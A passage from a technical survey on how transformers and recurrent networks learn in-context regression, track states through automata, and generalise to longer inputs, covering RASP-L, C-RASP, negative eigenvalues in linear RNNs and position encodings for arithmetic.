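Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the model prefers the general strategy. The evidence for memorising grows with N and eventually outweighs it. This explains why a model can first learn to solve new tasks and then lose the ability, as some of the networks trained on Markov chains did. Adding tasks delays the change in two ways, because it makes memorising more complex and reduces its advantage in loss. The predicted time of the change is

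N\* = [ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (c · ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio inside the brackets would quadruple the time.

With only the three constants fitted, the formula explained on average 97 per cent of the variance in the regression transformers' predictions. That is impressive, but the formula includes the two ideal strategies, so it predicts when a model will use each one, not how attention computes them. Compressed code size is also a crude measure of how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement. Models with wider MLPs memorised more, which the fitted formula captured as a smaller complexity penalty. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the regression setting of Raventós and colleagues, using an architecture-dependent measure of complexity.

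The formula implies that the threshold may not be permanent, because enough training should eventually favour memorising as long as it has any advantage in loss. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, but in a simpler problem, drawing balls from urns. Raventós and colleagues trained small regression models four times as long and found the threshold unchanged. Both results could be right if the drift in regression takes far longer than anyone has trained, or if the advantage of memorising becomes too small to matter.

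Two theoretical models calculate the effect of task diversity. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), with ten-dimensional inputs and 100 examples per prompt, the loss on new tasks rose during training when there were 10 training tasks and fell steadily when there were 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies labels that depend on x through a single inner product. Increasing the pool from 24 to 192 training tasks, with the total number of prompts fixed, narrowed the gap between familiar and new tasks. A learner with a fixed kernel lost some accuracy on the familiar tasks, while a learner that could adapt its features mostly just improved on the new ones.

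### From regression to language models

The regression experiments show that ordinary training can produce a network that runs a learning algorithm in a single pass, and that the network doesn't always learn the algorithm with the lowest training loss. They don't show that language models learn from examples in the same way. A regression model trains only on lists of examples in one format, and text contains few such lists. Raventós and colleagues also point out that it isn't clear how to divide text into tasks or count them, so their threshold has no direct equivalent for a language model.

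Two 2023 papers cited by Fu and colleagues directly compared learning from a prompt with gradient descent and disagreed. Dai and colleagues concluded that language models given examples in a prompt behave much like models fine-tuned by gradient descent, while Shen and colleagues argued that real language models do not learn from prompts by gradient descent.

Some prompts also don't require the model to learn a new rule. Garg and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues on tasks where language models did well even when the labels in the prompt were random. Random labels would make regression impossible, because the labels are the only source of information about w. On the language tasks, the model presumably recognised a familiar task from the inputs and format, which is closer to the memorising strategy than to gradient descent.

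## Tracking a state through a sequence

The examples in a regression prompt can come in any order, because least squares gives the same answer for every order. In other tasks, order matters because each token changes the state left by earlier tokens. Suppose five objects stand in the order ABCDE and each instruction swaps the objects in two positions. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives BCADE, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE.

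A finite automaton is the general form of such a task. It has a finite set of states (here the 120 possible orders), a finite set of inputs (the swaps), and a rule δ that gives the next state:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here q_t is the state after step t and σ_t is the input at that step. Parity is an automaton with two states. The inputs determine the state exactly, unlike in a hidden Markov process.

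A recurrent network can store the state and apply the rule once per token. A transformer could apply it once per layer, but *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that each update then moves the state up a layer, so the model runs out of layers on long inputs.

### Combining steps in pairs

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, prove that a transformer can always track the state with far fewer layers than there are steps in the sequence. Each position stores the effect of a run of steps instead of a state. The network can then combine two neighbouring runs before it knows the starting state.

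Take the eight swaps (1 2), (2 3), (3 4), (1 5), (2 4), (1 3), (4 5) and (2 3), where (1 2) swaps the objects in positions 1 and 2. The table shows the effect of each run on ABCDE.

| Layer | Runs of steps and their effects |
|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 1–2: BCADE; steps 3–4: EBDCA; steps 5–6: CDABE; steps 7–8: ACBED |
| 2 | Steps 1–4: ECDAB; steps 5–8: CADEB |
| 3 | Steps 1–8: DEABC |

The effect EBDCA means that the objects in positions 1 and 5 trade places, as do those in positions 3 and 4. Applying it to BCADE gives ECDAB, the result of the first four steps. Making the eight swaps one at a time also gives DEABC.

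To get this result, position 8 attends to position 7 in the first layer, position 6 in the second and position 4 in the third. Every other position attends back by the same distances of 1, 2 and 4, so the network finds the state after every step. Attention only has to select a token at a fixed distance, and the MLP combines the two effects. The depth grows with log₂ T for T steps, so 100 steps take about seven rounds. The size of the vectors grows in proportion to the number of states, and the MLP's width grows with the square of that number. The fast solution to the k-hop task uses the same doubling.

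### Shallower solutions and their limit

A transformer can simulate some automata with a fixed number of layers at any input length. Parity needs only a counter, and a one-bit memory needs only a head that attends to the last token that wrote to it. A 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes shows that counters and memory units like these are enough to build a large class of automata, called solvable. Liu and colleagues use this result to construct a transformer whose depth depends on the number of states but not on the input length, although the MLPs that compute remainders have to widen as inputs get longer.

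Tracking three objects is solvable with two counters, because every rearrangement of the objects is a rotation, possibly combined with a swap. One counter tracks whether the number of swaps is odd. The other adds up the rotations modulo 3, reversing a rotation's direction when an odd number of swaps separates it from a fixed reference point.

A transformer needs only two layers to track a robot that moves left or right along a corridor of any length and stays put when it hits a wall. The network finds the robot's latest contact with a wall and adds up the moves since then. Liu and colleagues found attention heads that detect these contacts in a trained network.

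Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the order of five objects through any number of rearrangements unless two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal. The result holds even if the transformer's width grows polynomially with sequence length and its numerical precision grows logarithmically. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits with majority-vote gates can solve, while NC¹ allows circuits of logarithmic depth but limits each gate to two inputs. David Barrington proved in 1986 that combining permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but no one has proved it.

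We can conclude little from the limit about lists of moderate length, because a few more layers let the pairing method handle a much longer list. At moderate lengths, it is harder to tell whether training finds a reliable solution.

### How learned shortcuts break

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 steps and supplying the correct state after each step. For every automaton, including the one that tracks five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. More complex automata needed deeper networks. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued.

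The solutions were less reliable on unusual inputs. The researchers trained the parity networks on strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. About 99.8 per cent of 100-bit strings generated this way have between 35 and 65 ones. Accuracy fell when they changed the proportion of ones, and the errors occurred at counts that were rare in training. This suggests that the networks counted the ones and learned which counts are odd, instead of flipping a state at each 1. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped but did not solve the problem.

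An LSTM maintained perfect accuracy in all these tests. It also learned to track five objects when the training data revealed only a small fraction of the states, while transformers often failed. A transformer matched the LSTM's performance on longer and unusual inputs when it wrote out each state and attended mainly to recent tokens.

### Errors in a one-bit memory

Transformers show a weakness even on a very simple memory task. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) use strings of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" has no effect, and "read" must return the latest stored bit. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0. A single attention head can solve the task by attending to the latest write.

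The researchers trained a six-layer transformer with 19 million parameters on strings of 256 instructions, 80 per cent of them "ignore". It seemed to learn the task perfectly, but made occasional errors when the share of "ignore" instructions changed to 98 or 10 per cent. The error rate varied between random initializations and even between points in the same training run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

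The two kinds of test string pose different problems. When 98 per cent of the instructions are "ignore", a string contains only three or four writes, so the relevant one may be far away and its attention weight may be diluted. When only 10 per cent are "ignore", a string contains about 115 writes, and the head has to weight the latest above all the others. Sharper attention reduces dilution but can make a head put most of its weight on the wrong write. Liu and colleagues prove for a simplified one-layer model that even hard attention selects the wrong position unless the weights for content and position satisfy an exact condition.

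Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in search of a remedy. Penalizing diffuse attention reduced errors about tenfold. Larger models and more of the original data also helped, but far less than adding the rare kinds of string to the training data. Even then, only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors. They suggest that similar failures cause some of the false statements language models make about a text they have been given, but they did not test this.

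### Two algorithms for tracking permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tested which shortcut language models learn by training them to follow permutations of three or five objects. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, and a million sequences of 100 permutations. The models had to give the state after each permutation.

Some models learned an associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring permutations into longer and longer runs, as in the table above. Others learned a parity-associative algorithm. They first determined whether the permutations so far amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible states, and then combined runs to find the rest of the answer. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model tracked the state one step at a time.

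Several kinds of evidence separate the two algorithms:

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Reading parity from internal vectors with a linear classifier | Impossible, or possible only in the last layer | Possible from early layers |
| Early attention heads | No heads that single out odd permutations | Some heads attend to odd permutations |
| Order of learning | Parity and state improve together | Parity first, then the full state |
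| Sequences longer than in training | Parity and state fail at the same length | Parity stays accurate for longer than the state |

Li and colleagues also changed the first permutation in a sequence and then restored the original internal vectors for the first few positions at one layer. If the original answer returns, later layers still depend on information from those positions. In both types of model, the number of positions they had to restore grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the length of the runs. In parity-associative models, restoring too few positions in the middle layers often gave a state that was correct except for its parity. These tests rule out some algorithms but don't establish every detail of how the models combine permutations.

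The associative models usually learned faster and handled longer sequences better. The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those trained from random weights tended to learn the parity-associative one. Model size made little difference.

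Training a model on another task first could determine which algorithm it learned. Models that first learned to predict parity then learned the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models that first predicted tokens in artificial documents, each with its own mixture of topics, always learned the associative algorithm on the three-object task. Predicting random tokens had no effect. The parity shortcut suits attention because a head can spread its weight over the odd permutations, but the second step is harder. Li and colleagues suspect that models complete it with fragile rules or memorised cases.

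### How gradient descent learns a comparison

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) follows training step by step on two simpler tasks. Each task is to recognise a regular language, meaning a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. One of these languages, "even pairs", contains the strings of a's and b's in which "ab" and "ba" occur an even number of times in total. Each occurrence marks a change of letter, so the total is even exactly when the first and last letters are the same. One attention head can make this comparison because it involves only two tokens.

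The model has one softmax attention layer and a linear readout, and all weights start at zero. Strings with a single letter always belong to the language, so training begins by giving the first position a positive readout score. The head then learns to attend more to the first letter when it matches the last, and less when it doesn't. In strings that don't match, attention moves to later positions, especially the second, and the readout scores of these positions become negative. The weighted average of the scores can then separate strings in the language from those outside it.

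After this rapid phase, the attention weights barely change. The readout keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of training time, and turns towards the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. In the token-selection results described earlier, the attention weights themselves moved towards such a direction.

The trained comparison also solves parity, without further training, if the model applies it repeatedly. At each step, the model compares the first and last letters, appends "a" if they match or "b" if they don't, and deletes the first letter. Starting from "abb", this gives "bbb" and then "bba". The final "a" means the original string had an even number of b's. When Huang and colleagues instead trained a model to write out all the steps while keeping the original string, the gradient vanished unless they mixed in examples of even pairs.

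The proof uses every possible string of each length, a separate vector for each letter at each position, and a learning rate for attention that drops after the first phase. The main experiments used strings of at most six letters. The result explains how attention learns to compare two tokens, but not how it could learn the paired steps that tracking five objects requires.

### Recurrent networks need less data

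Transformers have problems besides long inputs. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many examples a network needs to learn modular addition when it is trained and tested on the same lengths. They compared a six-layer transformer with recurrent networks, testing 15 combinations of learning rate and random start for each amount of data. The table below shows the smallest number of examples with which at least one run learned parity on strings of 2 to 10 bits.

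| Training signal | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 549 | 21 |
| Running results written after the whole input | 198 | 692 |
| Running result at each input token | 313 | 4 |

When trained only on final answers for strings of up to 20 bits, the transformer never learned the task, while the LSTM needed 64 examples. The LSTM did worse when it had to write the results after the input, probably because it then had to store the whole string, whereas a transformer can look back at it.

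To test whether networks use one rule for all lengths, Ebrahimi and colleagues define a sharing factor:

κ = (total examples for separate networks, one per length) / (examples for one network that handles all lengths)

If κ is above 1, examples of one length help the network learn others. For addition modulo 5 with written steps, the transformer's κ was 0.28, so a single network trained on all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as separate networks, one for each length, needed in total. Recurrent networks had κ values well above 1, except when they wrote their results after the input. Networks with high κ also tended to succeed on longer inputs. These results suggest that a transformer often learns a different solution for each length, even when a single rule would cover them all.

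### Negative eigenvalues

LSTMs are slow to train because their nonlinear updates have to run one after another. Linear recurrent networks avoid this by updating their state H with a matrix that depends on the current token x_t:

H_t = A(x_t) · H_{t−1} + B(x_t)

Linear updates can be combined in pairs, so training can process many tokens in parallel. But popular linear RNNs, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, restrict the eigenvalues of A to between 0 and 1. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) proves that such networks can't compute parity for sequences of arbitrary length with finite precision. On a long run of ones, the state either settles or keeps growing in one direction, whereas parity alternates. Allowing an eigenvalue of −1 solves the problem, because the network can then flip the sign of its state at every 1.

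Swaps need a negative eigenvalue too. DeltaNet uses A = I − βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1 and β lies between 0 and 1. For two objects, let k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 1. The update then replaces both values with their average and loses track of which was which. Doubling β to 2 gives

A = [0 1; 1 0]

which exchanges the two values. The eigenvalues are now 1 and −1.

Grazzi and colleagues extended the range to between −1 and 1 by changing one formula, which adds no computation. With this change, Mamba and DeltaNet models trained on parity with up to 40 bits went from chance to perfect accuracy on strings of 40 to 256 bits. A modified one-layer DeltaNet also learned to track five objects through swaps and generalised to longer sequences, while the unmodified version, even with five layers, barely generalised beyond the training length. Mamba still did poorly on this task because its diagonal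 matrices can't exchange two values. Permutations that move three objects at once were harder for all the models, since one DeltaNet update can make only one swap.

### The cost in recall

The drawback of recurrence is that the state has a fixed size. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Olmo Hybrid* that one recurrent layer of their model stores about 1 MiB, while a standard attention layer of comparable size stores 512 MiB after 32,000 tokens. In their test of retrieving one bit from a list of 128, a linear recurrent network was correct 68 per cent of the time and a transformer almost always. The recurrent network's accuracy was 67 per cent without negative eigenvalues, so they did not cause its errors.

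The same weakness appears less consistently in language models. Grazzi and colleagues list results for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the same data. A transformer scored 66.6 against DeltaNet's 49.5 on one test of extracting information from documents, and 27.4 against 17.2 on another. DeltaNet did better on a third, scoring 37.4 against 31.5. Adding negative eigenvalues to a smaller DeltaNet raised its scores on two of these tests and lowered its score on the other.

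Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent layers. Merrill and colleagues tested them on short programs that swap the values of five variables and then use one of the variables to look up a bit in a list, which requires both state tracking and recall. A hybrid with negative eigenvalues stayed almost perfect at up to 128 swaps and 128 bits, while the transformer and the purely recurrent network both got worse. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57 per cent at the longest setting, where guessing gives 50. Several large hybrids, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use recurrent layers without negative eigenvalues.

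In trained language models, too, attention and recurrent layers seem to divide the work. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) let hybr models read a context, then kept only the attention memory or only the recurrent state. The models could not use the recurrent state to look up particular items.

At a larger scale, Merrill and colleagues trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters and compared it with Olmo 3, a similar transformer. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. But it isn't clear that better state tracking caused this. On code, where tracking variables should matter, the hybrid scored 17.1 to Olmo 3's 19.6 after pretraining, and 32.9 to 32.1 after a further stage of training. Merrill and colleagues hypothesize that an architecture able to express more subtasks learns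 more from each token.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned permutation tracking into code that occasionally prints values. Linear recurrent networks still succeeded and transformers still failed. Unlike a list of swaps, however, code may not fully reveal each action, and linear networks could then do worse than nonlinear ones. In that case, the network has to track several possible states until a printed value shows which one is correct.

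Another way to add recurrence is to apply the same transformer layers repeatedly. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that this helped models track states over longer sequences, while enlarging a transformer of fixed depth helped much less. The gain depended on how the input represented operations and positions, and the best results came from giving each operation its own token. On much longer sequences, accuracy still fell almost to chance.

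## Copying, sorting and adding on longer inputs

Many of the transformers in the previous section tracked a state well at their training lengths but failed on longer sequences. On some other tasks, transformers learn rules that carry over to longer inputs, but it is hard to guess which ones. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found that small transformers trained to sort up to 35 numbers could also sort 50. Similar networks couldn't copy strings made from two symbols when the strings were longer than those in training, although most programmers would call copying the easier task. Zhou and colleagues propose that success on longer inputs depends on whether the task has a short program in a language whose operations match a transformer's.

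### A sorting program for attention

Their language is a restricted form of RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. RASP programs have no loops or branches, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Some lines transform each token separately, as an MLP does. Others work like attention, comparing the current token with every visible token, selecting those that pass a test and combining their values.

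RASP also allows programs that training is unlikely to find. RASP-L, the "learnable" version, limits values to small whole numbers and restricts what a program can do with positions. A program can check which of two positions comes first and move one step forward or back, but it can't halve a position or subtract one position from another. Such arithmetic may need different weights for every input length. RASP-L also lets a program take the minimum or maximum of the selected values.

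Sorting a list of distinct numbers takes one line:

next token = the smallest visible token greater than the current token

Suppose the list is 4, 12, 3, 7 and the model has already written 3 and 4. The visible tokens greater than 4 are 12 and 7, so it writes 7, and then 12 in the next step. An attention head can do this with the score

score(k) = 2V · [k > current token] − k

Here V is the number of different tokens, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With V = 100 and a current token of 4, the tokens 12, 7, 4 and 3 score 188, 193, −4 and −3, so hard attention selects the 7. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the list, so the same weights work on longer lists unless softmax dilution blurs the selection.

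### The conjecture and its tests

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on short inputs will probably handle longer ones under three conditions:

- **Realizability:** one transformer with fixed weights can do the task at every length.
- **Simplicity:** a RASP-L program can express what that transformer does.
- **Diversity:** the training data rule out every shorter RASP-L program that would give wrong answers elsewhere.

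The counting task shows why training on varied lengths matters. The prompt gives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. Models trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly up to a length of 150, but those trained on a single length didn't generalise at all, perhaps because "stop after that many tokens" fitted their data as well as "stop at the second number".

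In the main tests, networks with two to six layers learned a separate vector for each position. The researchers placed training examples at different points in a longer context window so that the vectors for later positions were also trained. The table gives the share of fully correct outputs on inputs ten tokens longer than any in training.

| Task | RASP-L program found? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
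| Counting | Yes | 100% |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | 100% |
| Copying distinct tokens | Yes | 96% |
| Sorting | Yes | 96% |
| Copying with repeated tokens | No | 0% |
| Addition | No | 0% |
| Parity | No | 0% |
| Addition in a new format | Yes | 100% |
| Parity in a new format | Yes | 100% |

Zhou and colleagues report 0 per cent for parity, which presumably means no better than chance, since a guess at a single bit is right half the time.

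Zhou and colleagues also gave the models random sequences of numbers to test whether they had learned the intended counting rule. The models nearly always predicted the previous number plus one, as the rule requires, and most of their errors were stopping too early. This supports the idea that the models had learned something like the program, though the researchers say only that RASP-L predicts success, not that the trained weights resemble a compiled program.

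RASP-L also predicted the result of one experiment better than polynomial degree did. The task was to compute the AND of 20 bits, but the last five bits were always 1 in training. A learner that prefers low-degree functions would ignore those five bits, while one that prefers simple RASP-L programs would check all 20, because searching the whole string for a 0 takes one line and skipping positions would make the program more complicated. When the researchers put zeros among the last five bits, the transformer answered every test correctly.

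### Why repeated tokens break copying

If all the tokens in a string are distinct, an induction head can copy the string by looking up which token followed the one just written. Models trained on strings of up to 40 distinct tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly.

In the string "abaab", however, the letter "a" is followed twice by "b" and once by "a", so after writing "a" the model can't determine the next letter from that letter alone. Matching several recent tokens helps only while those combinations are unique. A binary string of 50 tokens contains 46 sequences of five consecutive tokens, but only 32 different sequences are possible, so at least one must repeat.

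The model could instead attend by position. The token it needs is always the same distance back while it copies a given string, but that distance depends on the string's length. A model trained on strings of up to 40 tokens has never had to look back 50 tokens. Finding the right position in RASP-L would require subtracting the string's length from the current position, and RASP-L doesn't allow that subtraction.

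### Formats that make addition and parity easy

Addition has a similar problem, since the model must find the two digits that belong in the same column. Writing the answer from left to right causes another problem, because the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of both numbers. For example, 381 + 619 is 1000, but 380 + 619 is 999.

Zhou and colleagues put a letter before each digit to mark its column and reversed the answer. The sum 54 + 37 = 91 became

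a5 b4 + a3 b7 > b1 a9

After writing "b", the model can look up the digits after the earlier b's, 4 and 7. They add up to 11, so it writes 1. For column a, it adds 5 and 3, plus any carry. It can work out the carry from the previous column's digits and the answer digit it wrote there. There is a carry if the two digits add up to more than 9, or if they add up to exactly 9 and the model wrote 0.

With random numbers, the column letters were enough for both the normal and the reversed order to generalise to longer sums. But long carries are rare in random sums. Two random digits add to 9 only one time in ten, so a carry passes through five given columns about once in 100,000 cases. On sums with the longest possible carries, only the reversed order generalised. Most runs added 50-digit numbers perfectly once training included more than 40 digits. The normal order also worked after the researchers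 trained on carries of every length. This is consistent with the diversity condition, because a shortcut that checks only a few columns to the right fails on such data.

For parity, the new format labels every bit and adds a scratchpad with the label of each 1 and the running parity:

a0 b0 c1 d1 e0 > + c − d +

Here + means even and − means odd. All models trained on up to 40 bits solved 50-bit strings perfectly. Models trained with a shorter scratchpad, which gave the number of ones modulo 10 before the answer, didn't generalise. On the most-frequent-symbol task, a scratchpad that involved sorting the symbols lowered the score from 100 per cent to 0. As on the cycle task, each intermediate step has to be easy to learn.

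### C-RASP and an idealised learner

Zhou and colleagues could show that a task had a RASP-L program by writing one, but they had no way to prove that none existed. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, closed this gap with a more precise language called C-RASP. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add or subtract these counts, and compare them. Majority takes a single comparison:

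(number of 1s so far) > (number of 0s so far)

Programs in the extended version can also use positions at regular intervals, such as every second position, and relations over a limited distance, such as "directly before". Of these two additions, an induction head needs only the limited-distance relations.

Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of arbitrary length. For any task that C-RASP can express on an input of length 2N, a summary of the first half with about log N bits is enough to compute everything the model needs in the second half. Heads that can't pick out distant positions by number can only sort earlier tokens into a fixed number of groups and average over each. Copying 1,000 random bits requires all 1,000 of them, far more than the 10 bits needed to store a count of up to 1,000. Parity and the one-bit memory task from the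 previous section have no C-RASP program either.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each n, it sees the correct output for every input of up to n/2 tokens. Among the transformers with a context window of n that fit all these data, it chooses one with nearly the lowest complexity penalty. The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and

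Σⱼ (score between positions 1 and j that comes from position alone)²

The last term discourages heads from attending to a distant token just because of its position. The learner also considers only transformers in which the effect of position depends on relative distance. If a C-RASP program expresses the task, then for every large enough n, any transformer the learner chooses is correct on all inputs up to length n, twice the length it trained on.

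The proof works by elimination. The penalty leaves only a finite number of possible algorithms. Each wrong one fails on an input of some length, and the learner rejects it once the training data include that input. Eventually, only correct algorithms remain.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory with ordinary training on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. They trained networks on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. The networks generalised on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the four for which the researchers had proved that no such program exists. The researchers chose training settings partly by performance on lengths up to 100, so results on lengths from 101 to 150 are better evidence of generalisation. Real training doesn't use the penalty that the theory assumes, though the researchers argue that standard starting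 weights have a similar effect on the positional term. The theorem also doesn't give the length at which generalisation begins.

### How long the training strings must be

In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) study how long the training strings must be to distinguish the correct C-RASP program from every other program up to a given size. Chen and colleagues had earlier found limits on this length for programs of depth one and for some of depth two. Yang and colleagues prove that for unrestricted programs of depth two or more, the required length grows faster than any computable function of program size, so no formula or algorithm can supply it for C-RASP in general.

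Their proof uses equations in whole numbers, such as x · y = z. For any system of such equations, they construct a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different letters solve the system. If one could compute a sufficient string length, one could decide whether the system has a solution by trying every string up to that length. But the theorem that settled Hilbert's tenth problem shows that no algorithm can decide this for all systems.

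The result rules out a general guarantee that training up to a given length will make the model right at every length. But it concerns the worst program of each size, so it doesn't show that any particular task is hard. For example, learning majority among programs of depth one requires only strings whose length grows with the square of the largest constant in the program.

Such guarantees do exist for fixed-precision transformers, which round all numbers to the same number of bits at every input length. Yang and colleagues prove that strings of length exponential in the model's size are always enough for the guarantee and sometimes necessary. But these transformers are a weaker class of models. They can't compute majority at all lengths, because on a long enough string rounding removes the difference between a tie and a narrow win. Real hardware has fixed precision too, but this limitation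 matters less at practical lengths.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, also consider the number of training examples. Suppose the task is to detect whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. Only about three in a million random 15-letter strings do, so a model that always answers "no" fits nearly any training set of such strings. The same model would be wrong on 78 per cent of random 60-letter strings.

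More generally, they compare a learned fixed-precision transformer with the correct one as both read a string. Neither can erase what earlier tokens have contributed, so the pair passes through a series of states without ever returning to an earlier one. Let C be an upper limit on the number of steps in this series. With N training strings of length K, and with high probability,

error on longer strings ≤ constant / (N · P(K))

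Here the constant depends on the size of the models, and P(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials, each with success probability 1/s, where s is the number of letters in the alphabet. With s = 4 and C = 10, P(K) is about one in a million for strings of length 10 and more than one half for strings of length 40. Making the strings four times as long therefore reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of more than 500,000. Beyond length 40, adding strings helps more than lengthening them.

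In Henry and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on longer strings also needed far fewer examples to generalise to five times the training length. The theory predicts this pattern but not the actual numbers, because its constants are far too large for practical use. It also doesn't cover position encodings, except in an extension to heads that attend only to nearby tokens.

### Position encodings that align digits

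The column letters in Zhou and colleagues' addition format double the length of the input, and the model has to write them in its answer. A position encoding can supply the same information without extra tokens. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, give the same position number to all digits of the same significance. For 653 + 49 = 702, with padding zeros and the answer reversed, the numbers might be:

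| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The next digit always comes from the column numbered one lower than the current token's number. At "=", which has number 9, the model needs the digits numbered 8, which are 3 and 9. At the 2, it needs those numbered 7, which are 5 and 4. The rule is the same for numbers of any length. During training, the numbering starts at a random point so that the model also learns vectors for position numbers it will need only on longer sums.

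One-layer transformers trained with this encoding on sums of up to 30 digits reached a median accuracy above 95 per cent on sums of up to 200 digits, the longest tested. Training on up to 10 digits was enough to reach that accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits, and training on up to 20 was enough for sums of up to 135. Networks with no position encoding, or with ordinary position numbers that began at a random value, did not generalise well. Six-layer networks did slightly worse than shallower ones, and Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper networks find shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

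McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, developed a similar method called Abacus embeddings. It numbers each digit from the start of its own number, and all numbers are written with the last digit first, so digits in the same column share a position vector. Models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits reached up to 99 per cent accuracy on 100-digit sums and generalised to 120 digits, six times the training length. The previous record was 2.5 times. On sums beyond the training range with up to 100 digits, a standard network with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9 per cent accuracy. Feeding the input into every layer and applying the same layers repeatedly raised this to 99.1 per cent.

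These results suggest that aligning the digits was the main obstacle, and that the arithmetic within each column was comparatively easy. But the researchers supplied the alignment, so the networks didn't have to learn it. Abacus embeddings require only a way to identify where each number begins, while position coupling requires a numbering scheme designed for each task. Both methods also have a maximum length, because the model can use only position vectors that have been trained.

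The choice of general-purpose encoding can also make a task easier or harder for a transformer. Zhou and colleagues found that rotary encoding generalised worse than learned position vectors on several of their tasks. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* had found that models with no encoding did surprisingly well. Huang and colleagues' proof that addition has no general solution covers models with learned position vectors or no encoding, but not models that number digits by column.

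### Does "short program" mean anything?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the conjecture could be untestable if researchers were free to choose a language that fits the results. For general-purpose languages, the choice changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, because any such language can run an interpreter for any other. RASP-L is too limited to run such interpreters, and forbidding one operation can make it impossible to write any program for a task that previously had a short one.

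This reasoning could be circular, because Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L to exclude operations that they expected transformers to learn badly. They concede that some of its restrictions may seem "somewhat contrived". Finding the shortest program for a task is also probably infeasible, so a short program may exist even if nobody has found one. RASP-L handles numerical methods poorly too, even though transformers learn linear regression from examples in the prompt.

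On the other hand, the researchers used RASP-L to find new formats for addition and parity that worked. C-RASP weakens the objection further, because Huang and colleagues connect it to a learner with an explicit penalty and can prove that some tasks have no C-RASP program. The explanation then depends on the architecture and the penalty rather than on the choice of language, as one would expect of an inductive bias.

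*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) studies transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. With this design, copying, parity and addition have simple solutions that repeat a RASP-L step, and the looped networks generalised better to longer inputs than the alternatives tested.

Training isn't guaranteed to find a program just because it is short. Abbe and colleagues expect a large transformer with random weights to mix many computations chaotically until one of them starts to reduce the loss. Training may never find a short program if none of its parts reduces the loss on its own. The conjecture avoids this problem by assuming that the model has already learned the task at its training lengths.

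### Scratchpads on longer problems

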